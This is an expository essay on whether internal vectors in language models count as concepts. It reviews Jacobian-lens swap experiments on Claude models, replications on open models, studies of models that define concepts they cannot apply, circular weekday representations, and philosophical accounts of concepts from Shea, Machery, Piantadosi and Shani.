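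Machery objects to Shea that we need a way to say which stored information belongs to a concept. This objection is more pressing for language models because every vector in the residual stream passes through the same weights, so in a loose sense the France vector has access to everything the model has learned. A more useful test is to change only that vector and see which of the model's answers change.

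### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The most extensive experiments of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that make a model likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

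Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Suppose we add a very small vector $\delta$ to it. The later layers process the change, and the final-layer stream shifts at that token and at later ones. For a small enough change, the shift at token $t'$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

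The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final stream changes as one number in the earlier stream changes.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a vector usually does with what it happens to do there. Suppose a direction raises the score for "France" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In the one prompt that asks for a capital, it also raises the score for "Paris" by 3. If we looked only at that prompt, we would call it a Paris direction. Across all ten, the average gain is 1 for "France" and 0.3 for "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over the source tokens, over the tokens that follow them, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

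$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The last step is to multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that belongs to one token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. To read an activation, the researchers compute

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

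and look at the highest-ranked tokens. An older method, the logit lens, does the same without $J_\ell$, as if directions meant the same thing in every layer.

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors in each sum, usually 25 at most, and only with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such sums can produce the J-space. The part of a typical activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of its variance.

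In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they just give the next token. The experiments focus on the layers in between, where the readouts often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Turning France into China

To replace France with China, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_{\text{France}}\; v_{\text{China}}]$. They then find how much of each vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone:

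$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. For example, let $v_{\text{France}} = (1,0,0)$, $v_{\text{China}} = (0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h = (2,0,5)$. The two country vectors overlap, so the France component alone gives $h$ a dot product of 1.2 with $v_{\text{China}}$, which could be mistaken for a sign that China is present. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and gives $c = (2,0)$. After the swap, the activation is $2v_{\text{China}} + (0,0,5) = (1.2,1.6,5)$. The 5, which could represent anything else about the text, is unchanged.

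The researchers applied the same edit for every question, at every token and across a band of middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the results for four questions about France. The model's answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, the continent from Europe to Asia, and the currency to the yuan.

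The full experiment had four kinds of things (countries, months, animals and number words), four questions about each kind, and 12 swaps per question, making 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps worked far more often for countries than for the other kinds, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials. Only six country swaps failed, so each of the four country questions must have had at least six successes in its 12 trials. Months and animals together succeeded in 34 of 96 trials at normal strength, and number words never did.

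Swaps tended to fail when the original item's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit. To explain the failures with number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its vectors for them may not line up with the vectors for tokens such as "three". The second explanation would mean that the failures come from a limitation of the method rather than of the model.

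The country results are good evidence that the model uses one vector to answer several kinds of question. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind, the swap would have changed at most one answer. ROME's edits, which change one stored link, often failed to spread to related facts, whereas the swap changes the cue that several links share.

But retrieval alone could explain much of this result. Switching a spreadsheet lookup from "France" to "China" would also change all the answers together. To show that the vector takes part in inference, researchers need a task whose answer isn't already stored for each country.

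### Reasoning through an unspoken step

Some tasks require the model to work out an unstated fact and then use it. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". The J-lens still showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one hidden step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

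Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the "spider" vector might just insert a different answer, if that vector already contains a little of "8". They also swapped the answers' own vectors, and restricted both kinds of swap to different ranges of layers. The swap of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If both swaps worked by inserting an answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

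The researchers also tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the hidden step by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same thing, without using the J-lens. They split this vector into the part that a few J-lens vectors could account for and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to have passed through the J-space in later layers.

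In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens for Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rhyming couplet, it had "fight" in the J-space before it began the second line, which ended in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the vector for the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

These results show that the output of one step can be the input to another, which retrieving a single fact does not show. In the matrix for capitals, a France cue retrieves Paris and the process ends. Here the model gets from webs to spiders, and whatever produces the number of legs then takes as input the spider vector, or the ant vector that researchers substituted for it.

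Even so, both steps in the spider example depend on specific content, and a system could get the answer by consulting one table about webs and another about legs. The best evidence of something more general comes from a task about the length of a line of text. The model answered 46 when asked how many characters were in the line, and "F" when asked for the first letter of that number. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, the answers changed to 65 and "S". Finding a first letter works for any word, and few texts can have mentioned the first letter of a line's character count. But this is only one operation, and none of these experiments tests whether the same J-lens vectors support a purely logical inference, such as the one about the parcel.

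### What survives without the J-space

The model also uses line length to decide where to break a line. But when the task was just to continue a passage with regular line breaks, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers did not move the break. So a model can use information for one task without making it available in this form for others.

An experiment with Spanish passages showed a similar division. The researchers swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question.

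| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted in it | Yes | Yes |

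Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed on nearly every trial, while the continuation and the detection of a switch hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. With the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Its scores for analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell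 much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

Gurnee and colleagues list recall of a single fact among the tasks that don't need the J-space, but scores on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall of facts, fell sharply without it. Swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" also changed the answer to a one-step question about capitals. This may be partly because inserting a vector and removing one test different things. A model may use "China" when researchers insert it, but find the capital in another way when they remove "France", since the word is still in the prompt.

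The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space. The claim that only flexible reasoning needs it would then be true whatever the experiments found. The claim is more interesting if we decide beforehand which tasks are flexible, as the researchers could for the Spanish passages.

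### Limits, commentary and replications

The J-lens is approximate, and its vocabulary is seriously limited because it has only one vector per token. For example, it finds "black" where the model probably represents blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, which let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the extension needs a list of words prepared in advance and sometimes shows the final answer too early. Some readouts of the ordinary J-lens also make no sense to the researchers, who don't know why.

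The J-lens also doesn't show how the words it lists fit together. A list containing "John", "Mary" and "loves", for example, wouldn't show who loves whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the lens directions help to bind things to their roles. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, removing these directions at the token for an entity reduced the study's measure of correct binding by about a third, more than removing random directions did. This suggests that the J-space contributes to binding, even if the list of words doesn't show it.

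The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory which holds that many specialized processes in the brain share a small amount of information. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They welcome the finding that the same vectors serve reporting and reasoning. They also note that J-lens readings are "spiky", with a few very large values and many small ones, as we would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. That would fit Shea's labels and Fodor's language of thought, though Dehaene and Naccache say only that the parallel deserves more work.

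Gurnee and colleagues also see important differences between the model and the brain. The brain keeps information active through loops, while a transformer passes it through each layer once. A J-space with about 25 active vectors also seems large compared with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Later tests found a smaller difference. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has subjective experience, and the results of the swaps don't depend on whether it does.

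The most direct check from outside Anthropic supports the main result. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the 192 swaps on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and 42% succeeded. Their swaps of hidden steps succeeded 52% of the time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings on an open model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

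Other parts of the study did not replicate. Sonnet 4.5 could often name a concept whose J-lens vector researchers had added while it read the prompt, but Qwen never could. Wang and Reid also asked three models to bring something to mind, and its name didn't appear in the J-lens. They argue that the lens can't detect anything a model holds without using it, because the method measures only influence on the output. This can't be the whole explanation, since "orange" did appear when researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Still, a concept's absence from the J-lens is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

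Their removal experiments suggest that single vectors are less essential than the swaps imply. Removing the vector for the thing a question was about left 72% of Qwen's correct answers intact, while removing an unrelated word's vector left all of them intact. So the vector mattered, but the model could usually answer correctly without it. *MicroLens* (2026) compared swaps with replacing whole activations in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Replacing the whole activation at a country's name, in one layer, changed the capital the model gave 99% of the time. Swapping only directions from the J-lens or the logit lens succeeded at most 73% of the time for capitals and at most 45% for the companies behind products. Much of what identifies a country or product to the model must therefore lie outside the swapped directions.

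*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest result against the workspace account. Llama 3.1 8B gave an accepting answer 46.7% of the time. Swapping the whole activation at the point of decision reduced this to zero. Swapping only the J-space part left it between 45.0% and 46.7%, but swapping only the remainder also reduced it to zero. Allowing up to 200 J-lens vectors made no difference.

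Weighing evidence sounds like flexible reasoning, so the account would not lead us to expect this. Its defenders could reply that a model with 8 billion parameters has a less developed workspace, or that it represents this decision in a way no single token captures. Both replies are plausible, but they need independent evidence. Without it, defenders could explain away any failure of the account.

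The case for countries is strong. One direction affects answers about capitals, languages, continents and currencies, and similar swaps work in an open model. The case for concepts in general is weaker, because the success rate is much lower for animals and numbers, and the J-lens can only find things with one-token names.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Behavior gives another reason not to generalize from a few successful uses. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

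The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they had to decide whether something was an example of it, produce an example, or edit one. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In a separate test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. Some models often contradicted themselves, and others rarely did.

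Mancoridis and colleagues argue that tests designed for people rely on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways. If everyone who can define a sonnet can also recognize one, asking for the definition is a good test of whether someone understands sonnets. A model that can define sonnets but not recognize them misunderstands in a way that people don't, so its correct definition is little evidence that it understands them. They call this a potemkin, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

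The figure of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate. The researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would mean no better than chance, since guessing would get half the classifications right. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is still a lot for models that had just given the right definition, but far from total failure.

The comparison with people is also doubtful. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a simple game. The argument works only if people are much more consistent than this, or at least fail in more predictable ways. Some of the models' mistakes may also have little to do with the concept. A model may fail at rhyme, for example, because its tokens represent sounds only indirectly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current ones.

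The basic point holds despite these criticisms. Giving a definition is only one use of a concept, and a model may have learned to do this from the many texts that contain the definition. On Shea's account, too, a label can give access to a stored definition but not to whatever is needed to recognize an example.

Gurnee and colleagues found a comparable split inside Sonnet 4.5, between naming an implied concept and avoiding it on instruction. They used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model could name the implied country, and it could also follow an instruction to name a different one. When the researchers removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name the concept. But when told to name something else, it gave the implied concept about five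 times as often as before.

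## Whether the vector itself is the concept

Swapping the France vector for the China vector changed Claude's answers about capitals, languages, continents and currencies. But the vector is only a list of numbers, and it had these effects because later layers responded to it in particular ways. We can call the weights that act on a vector its readers. There is then a short argument that no vector is a concept by itself:

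1. What a vector does depends on its readers.
2. In a model with different readers, the same numbers would do something else, or nothing useful.
3. Whether something is a concept of France depends on what it does.
4. So no vector is a concept of France by itself. The concept is at least the vector together with its readers.

### Does a concept include its readers?

An example from arithmetic supports the first premise. As Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), point out, a computer can store the fraction $a/b$ as the pair $(a,b)$ and add fractions with the rule

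$$(a,b)+(c,d) = (ad+cb,\ bd).$$

If pairs of numbers stand for fractions, and $(a,b)+(c,d)$ is defined as $(ad+cb,\ bd)$, then $(1,2)+(1,3)=(5,6)$, which is right because a half plus a third is five sixths. But nothing about the pair itself makes the first number the numerator. If the rule were $(ac,\ ad+cb)$, the same two pairs would add up to $(1,5)$, which would also be right, because $(1,2)$ would now stand for 2/1 and $(1,3)$ for 3/1. The usual rule for multiplication, $(ac,\ bd)$, works on both interpretations, so if a system only multiplied, we would have no reason to prefer either. Similarly, a vector may need to be used in several ways before it clearly stands for one thing.

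We can test the second premise without training another model. Suppose we exchange the first two coordinates of a transformer's residual stream everywhere, both in what each component writes and in the weights it uses to read. The new model generates exactly the same text as the old one. If the old model used $(1,0,\dots)$ for France and $(0,1,\dots)$ for Italy, the new model uses $(1,0,\dots)$ for Italy and would name Rome as that country's capital. So two models can behave identically while using the same vector for different countries.

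The premise is less plausible for closely related models. If researchers train a copy of a model a little further, the original's France vector will probably still work in the copy. But that would be because the parts of the model that read the vector have hardly changed, so this case doesn't count against the argument.

The third premise is more controversial. On the selected-effects theory, what a vector represents depends on why training produced it, not just on what it does now. But a vector's history isn't part of its numbers either, so someone who holds this theory can still agree that the numbers alone don't determine what the vector represents.

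The numbers in a vector still matter. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argue in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that two concepts must differ internally for a mind to tell them apart. If the representations of dogs and cats differed only in where they were stored, they wouldn't be distinct representations. In a transformer, the vectors for France and Peru pass through the same weights, so only their numbers can explain why one leads to Paris and the other to Lima.

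Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A woman can't be an aunt without a niece or nephew, but the niece or nephew isn't part of her. Written words are a closer comparison. The letters "gift" mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German reader, and if nobody could read, they would just be ink. We still say the word is on the page, and we don't count any reader's brain as part of it.

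Philosophers call the thing that does the representing a vehicle, and what it represents its content. In these terms, the vector is a vehicle, and its readers help determine its content. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which conflates the question of what models represent (for example, causes in the world or only patterns in text) with the question of which items, such as neurons or directions, do the representing. The argument from readers is about what gives a vector its content, so it doesn't show that the vehicle is anything larger than the vector.

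Counting the weights that read a vector as part of the concept would also have odd results. Every vector in a layer passes through the same weights, so the concepts of France and poetry would share nearly all their parts. A little more training would also change every concept in the model at once.

Part of the argument still holds, because most people would say that the English and German words are different words with the same spelling. Which word is on the page depends on the language as well as the letters. For the same reason, a France vector saved to a file is not a concept of France. It can be one only when it occurs in a model whose weights respond to it in the right way.

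### Weights, transformations and whole models

The concept could also be something other than a vector. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) sorts theories of concepts by their mathematics into four approaches, based on abstraction, similarity, functions and invariance. A vector is a natural choice if similarity matters most, but less natural if a concept is a function, as Frege thought.

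Beckmann and Queloz locate a feature in the weights and biases that dispose parts of a model to become active. On their view, activations only reveal that the model has the feature. This explains how a model can have a concept while it isn't using it. Someone in a dreamless sleep still has the concept of France, and so, presumably, does a model that isn't processing any text. Neither has an active representation of France, but both have the disposition to produce one.

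But a disposition can't take part in a thought. When a model works out which country has banned umbrellas, something that stands for France has to combine with something that stands for the ban. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't be what combines. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature as a direction, whose interpretation comes from how the model has been trained to use it. The two descriptions are compatible if the weights store the ability to represent France and the vector is the representation they produce.

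Philosophers disagree in a similar way about human concepts. Shea takes a concept to be a temporary label in working memory. Machery takes it to be a lasting body of information that a person uses by default. A person's concept of dogs, for example, is only part of the information they have stored about dogs. A vector in the residual stream is more like Shea's label, and the information in the weights is more like a concept in Machery's sense.

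Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, call vectors concepts but add a second kind of concept, the transformations that act on vectors. They identify the concept with the transformation itself, not with the matrix that determines it. Their longer paper, *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, gives the main formula. A matrix $M$ with rows $r_i(M)$ transforms a vector $u$ into

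$$\mathcal{L}[M](u) = \sum_i u_i\, r_i(M).$$

For example, if $u=(2,1)$ and the rows of $M$ are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0)$, the result is $(2,3,2)$.

Training fixes some of these matrices, but the model computes others from the prompt. In an attention head, $u$ can be the list of attention weights and the rows of $M$ the values computed at each token. The value at "France" is then a vector produced by one step and part of the reader in the next, which complicates the argument from readers.

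This account is too broad to settle whether the France vector is a concept, though. Under it, every token's vector is a concept, even if no person could interpret it, and so is an operation as simple as adding a fixed vector. The main transformations also apply to every token, so none of them is specifically about France. The idea works better for relations. "Capital of" takes France to Paris and Peru to Lima, so it is natural to think of it as something a model does to a vector.

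The largest candidate is the whole model. If concepts are abilities, a model has the concept of France if it can recognize references to France and draw the right conclusions from them. This avoids the problem about readers, because the model includes every part that reads the vector. It also fits how we normally talk, since we say that people, rather than parts of their brains, have concepts. Lovering and Pavlick's tests also apply to whole systems.

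A model's ability to deal with France itself needs explaining. Knowing only that the model has this ability doesn't tell us why a single edit changes its answers about both France's capital and its currency. We can explain this if the edit changes a vector that several later processes use. Having a concept is therefore different from being one, since the model can have the concept of France while the vector can be the representation it uses when it thinks about France.

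### Weekdays on a circle

A single direction may still be the wrong shape for a concept such as the day of the week. Two days after Saturday is Monday, but if a model placed the days along a line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, adding two to Saturday would give 7, which is past the end. On a circle, adding two days is always a turn of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule.

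*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles for days and months by grouping similar SAE directions. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. The circles lie in planes, so they are compatible with a version of the linear representation hypothesis that allows multidimensional features.

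Any point in a plane has two coordinates, so we need a way to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent,

$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b),$$

or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, and different breeds of dog might be features that are never active together. On a circle of radius 1, by contrast, a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't help.

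The circle is a candidate for the concept of a day of the week, and seven points on it are candidates for Monday, Tuesday and so on. It is less clear what the places between those points represent. Engels and colleagues thought the circle in Mistral 7B represented time as continuous, because mentioning an early hour moved a day's representation toward the day before and mentioning a late hour moved it toward the day after.

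Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). They averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved activations around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day's average, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Other small changes to the activations also had the least effect near the seven averages, and these stable areas stretched outward from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

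The gaps between days on the circle didn't seem to represent the time of day. Naming an hour moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" moved it, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model had to predict what time a train would leave, moving the representation along the circle had almost no effect. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by an hour or two. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the representations formed seven clusters with little between them.

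Gupta and colleagues removed the English names of the seven days from the measured output to test whether the steps only reflect English having a separate word for each day. The steps became smaller but didn't disappear.

These results favor the view that there are seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They also support the first premise of the argument from readers. Moving around the circle at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output much more smoothly than moving around it at layer 2. This suggests that we can't tell from the shape of a representation what the model will do with it, though the test is imperfect because the activations differ between the two layers as well as the readers.

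The stable areas could also help decide when two vectors count as the same concept. Cosine similarity has no natural cutoff for this. If later layers respond in nearly the same way throughout an area around "Monday", the edge of that area is a better cutoff. The concept's vehicle would then be a region, as Xiong proposes, but the model's responses would set its boundaries.

### The case for vectors

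Piantadosi and colleagues argue that human concepts are vectors too. Psychologists have found that concepts are graded in some ways and rule-like in others, and vectors seem able to explain both.

Similarity is the easiest case. The psychologist Roger Shepard represented things as points in a space, placing them closer together the more similar people judged them to be. When he applied this method to colors, it produced a color wheel. Distance can also explain why people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, if the vector for robins is closer to the vector for birds than the vector for geese is.

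Combining vectors is harder, but Piantadosi and colleagues describe a method that needs much less space than Smolensky's tensor products. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, we multiply the vectors for Washington and Virginia one position at a time. If Virginia is $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and Washington is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, their product is $(1,-1,-1,1)$, which has four entries, as they do. Dividing the product by Washington's vector in the same way gives back Virginia's.

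We can store a second fact by adding the product for Lyndon Johnson and Texas. If we divide the total by Washington's vector, we get Virginia plus some noise from the other fact. With thousands of random numbers in each vector, the noise is nearly at right angles to everything we stored, so it is easy to ignore. With the right operations, vectors can encode lists, trees and whole programs this way.

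To explain learning, they propose that people use a single set of concept vectors for many tasks, including sorting things, judging similarity and producing definitions. Each task transforms the shared vectors in its own way. What we learn about dogs in one task can then help with another, because training adjusts the shared dog vector to suit all the tasks. A phrase such as "things to take from a burning house" can also have a vector, even if nobody has thought of that category before.

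The paper accepts most of the argument from readers, though its title might suggest otherwise. It holds that a vector's meaning depends on its relations to other vectors and on what the system computes with them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) had already applied this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. So "concepts are vectors" is a claim about the vehicle of a concept, and readers can still help determine its content.

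Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Nobody knows what the numbers in a vector correspond to in the brain, and current models learn from far more text than a child hears. The methods they describe also have conflicting requirements. Binding works best when vectors are nearly at right angles, but similarity requires the vectors for similar concepts, such as robins and sparrows, to be close together, which causes interference. Critics similarly object that these ways of combining vectors give the wrong similarities between complex concepts. One solution would be to use a different version of each vector for each task, but this still has to be worked out.

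The flexibility of vectors is also a problem for the view that concepts are vectors. If vectors can encode any structure a computer can, then finding that people reason with rules, prototypes or theories is not evidence against the view, and it isn't strong evidence for it either. The case for the view is most convincing as a reply to people who think a list of numbers couldn't be a concept. We still need experiments to find out whether a particular vector in a model is one.

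### Should designers build concepts in?

Shani objects that nobody designed these vectors to be concepts. A human concept, as she uses the term, lets people sort things, generalize and communicate, and it stays stable across occasions and individuals. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that its features will do the same, and many of them change from one training run to the next. She concludes that models hold information about concepts only implicitly, in statistical associations, and that designers should make concepts explicit.

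Designers could train a model to predict a meaning that several wordings share, instead of the exact next token. They could also use a concept bottleneck, which makes the model first predict a set of named concepts and then base its answer on those predictions. The concepts can come from the model's own representations or from an outside source such as a database of facts. Shani also warns that merging tokens into larger units to save computation isn't the same as working with concepts.

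A bottleneck could help meet some of the earlier requirements. If every answer has to pass through a unit for France, we know the unit can affect answers about France. The designer's purpose might also supply a standard of correctness, as it does for a smoke alarm. But training could lead later layers to use the France unit for something that tends to go with France, such as wine. The unit's label would then be wrong, like the label on the "coff" feature.

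Being designed in seems to matter only through such effects. Nobody designed most human concepts, so design can't be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because someone deliberately put the label "France" in the spreadsheet of capitals, and that label isn't a concept. Shani accepts that building concepts into a model doesn't settle what it means for the model to represent one. Designers also have to choose whose concepts to use. Categories imposed from outside may be easier for people to understand, but they could erase distinctions the model would have learned.

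Her description of current models is probably too strong for countries. If a model's information about France were only spread through its associations, swapping two directions shouldn't have changed four different answers in the appropriate way. The results for months, animals and number words fit her description better, though they could be weaker because of the method.

### What to do with the word

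In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, an online discussion of his book, Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define more or less strictly. A strict definition could require everything he finds in human conceptual thinking, including working memory, control of attention and access to many kinds of stored information. A looser one could require only that a representation combine freely with others. Young children and some computer systems might have concepts in this looser sense, but we couldn't assume that they could do everything else people do with concepts.

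Shea advises researchers to specify which attributes they mean and what those attributes explain. This is good advice for work on language models, where researchers can easily show that a vector responds to France and then use the word "concept" to suggest much more. He thinks that current chatbots lack the mixture of reasoning and simulation he finds in people, whether or not we say they have concepts. The risk of his approach is that any vector can count as a concept under some definition, so the approach helps only if researchers choose a definition that explains something.

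Rule and Piantadosi argue that having a concept is a matter of degree. They are replying to Fodor, who held that people can't learn new basic concepts, because learning one would mean testing a hypothesis that already contained it. In their view, we shouldn't ask simply whether someone has a concept $c$. If $T(c)$ is the information needed to specify it and $R(c)$ is the part that the learner must still get from outside, then

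$$\text{degree of possession} = T(c) - R(c).$$

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary one, a person has to supply all of that information by typing. With one that has an unlabeled button for each of the 19 chapters, the person supplies only about 57 bits, enough to put the chapters in order. For one with a button for each of 4,850 sentences, they calculate 36,316 bits, but they seem to have used the natural logarithm by mistake. The correct figure is about 52,400, so this word processor contains 91% of the information, not 94%.

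The measure gives a good way to understand how a model could have more of a concept after training than before. But it depends on our already knowing what it is to represent the concept. The word processor with chapter buttons scores very highly, although it has no concept of a hobbit, and a large enough lookup table could score highly for France. A vector could also fall short of being a concept in ways this formula doesn't measure, such as combining with only a few properties.

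Edouard Machery went further in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, arguing that psychologists should stop using the word "concept." Some psychologists had taken concepts to be ideas of typical cases, others memories of particular cases, and others theories. Machery argued that people have all three, that they use them in different processes, and that the three have too little in common to form a single kind. He concluded that psychologists should study each one separately.

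A word can be useful even if it covers several kinds of thing. Psychologists still talk about memory, although remembering a phone number is different from remembering how to ride a bicycle. But Machery's advice would still be easy to follow in interpretability, where researchers already have more specific names, such as "function vector" and "SAE feature". For example, the "concept vectors" of Opiełka and colleagues could be called format-invariant vectors, and none of the experimental results would change.
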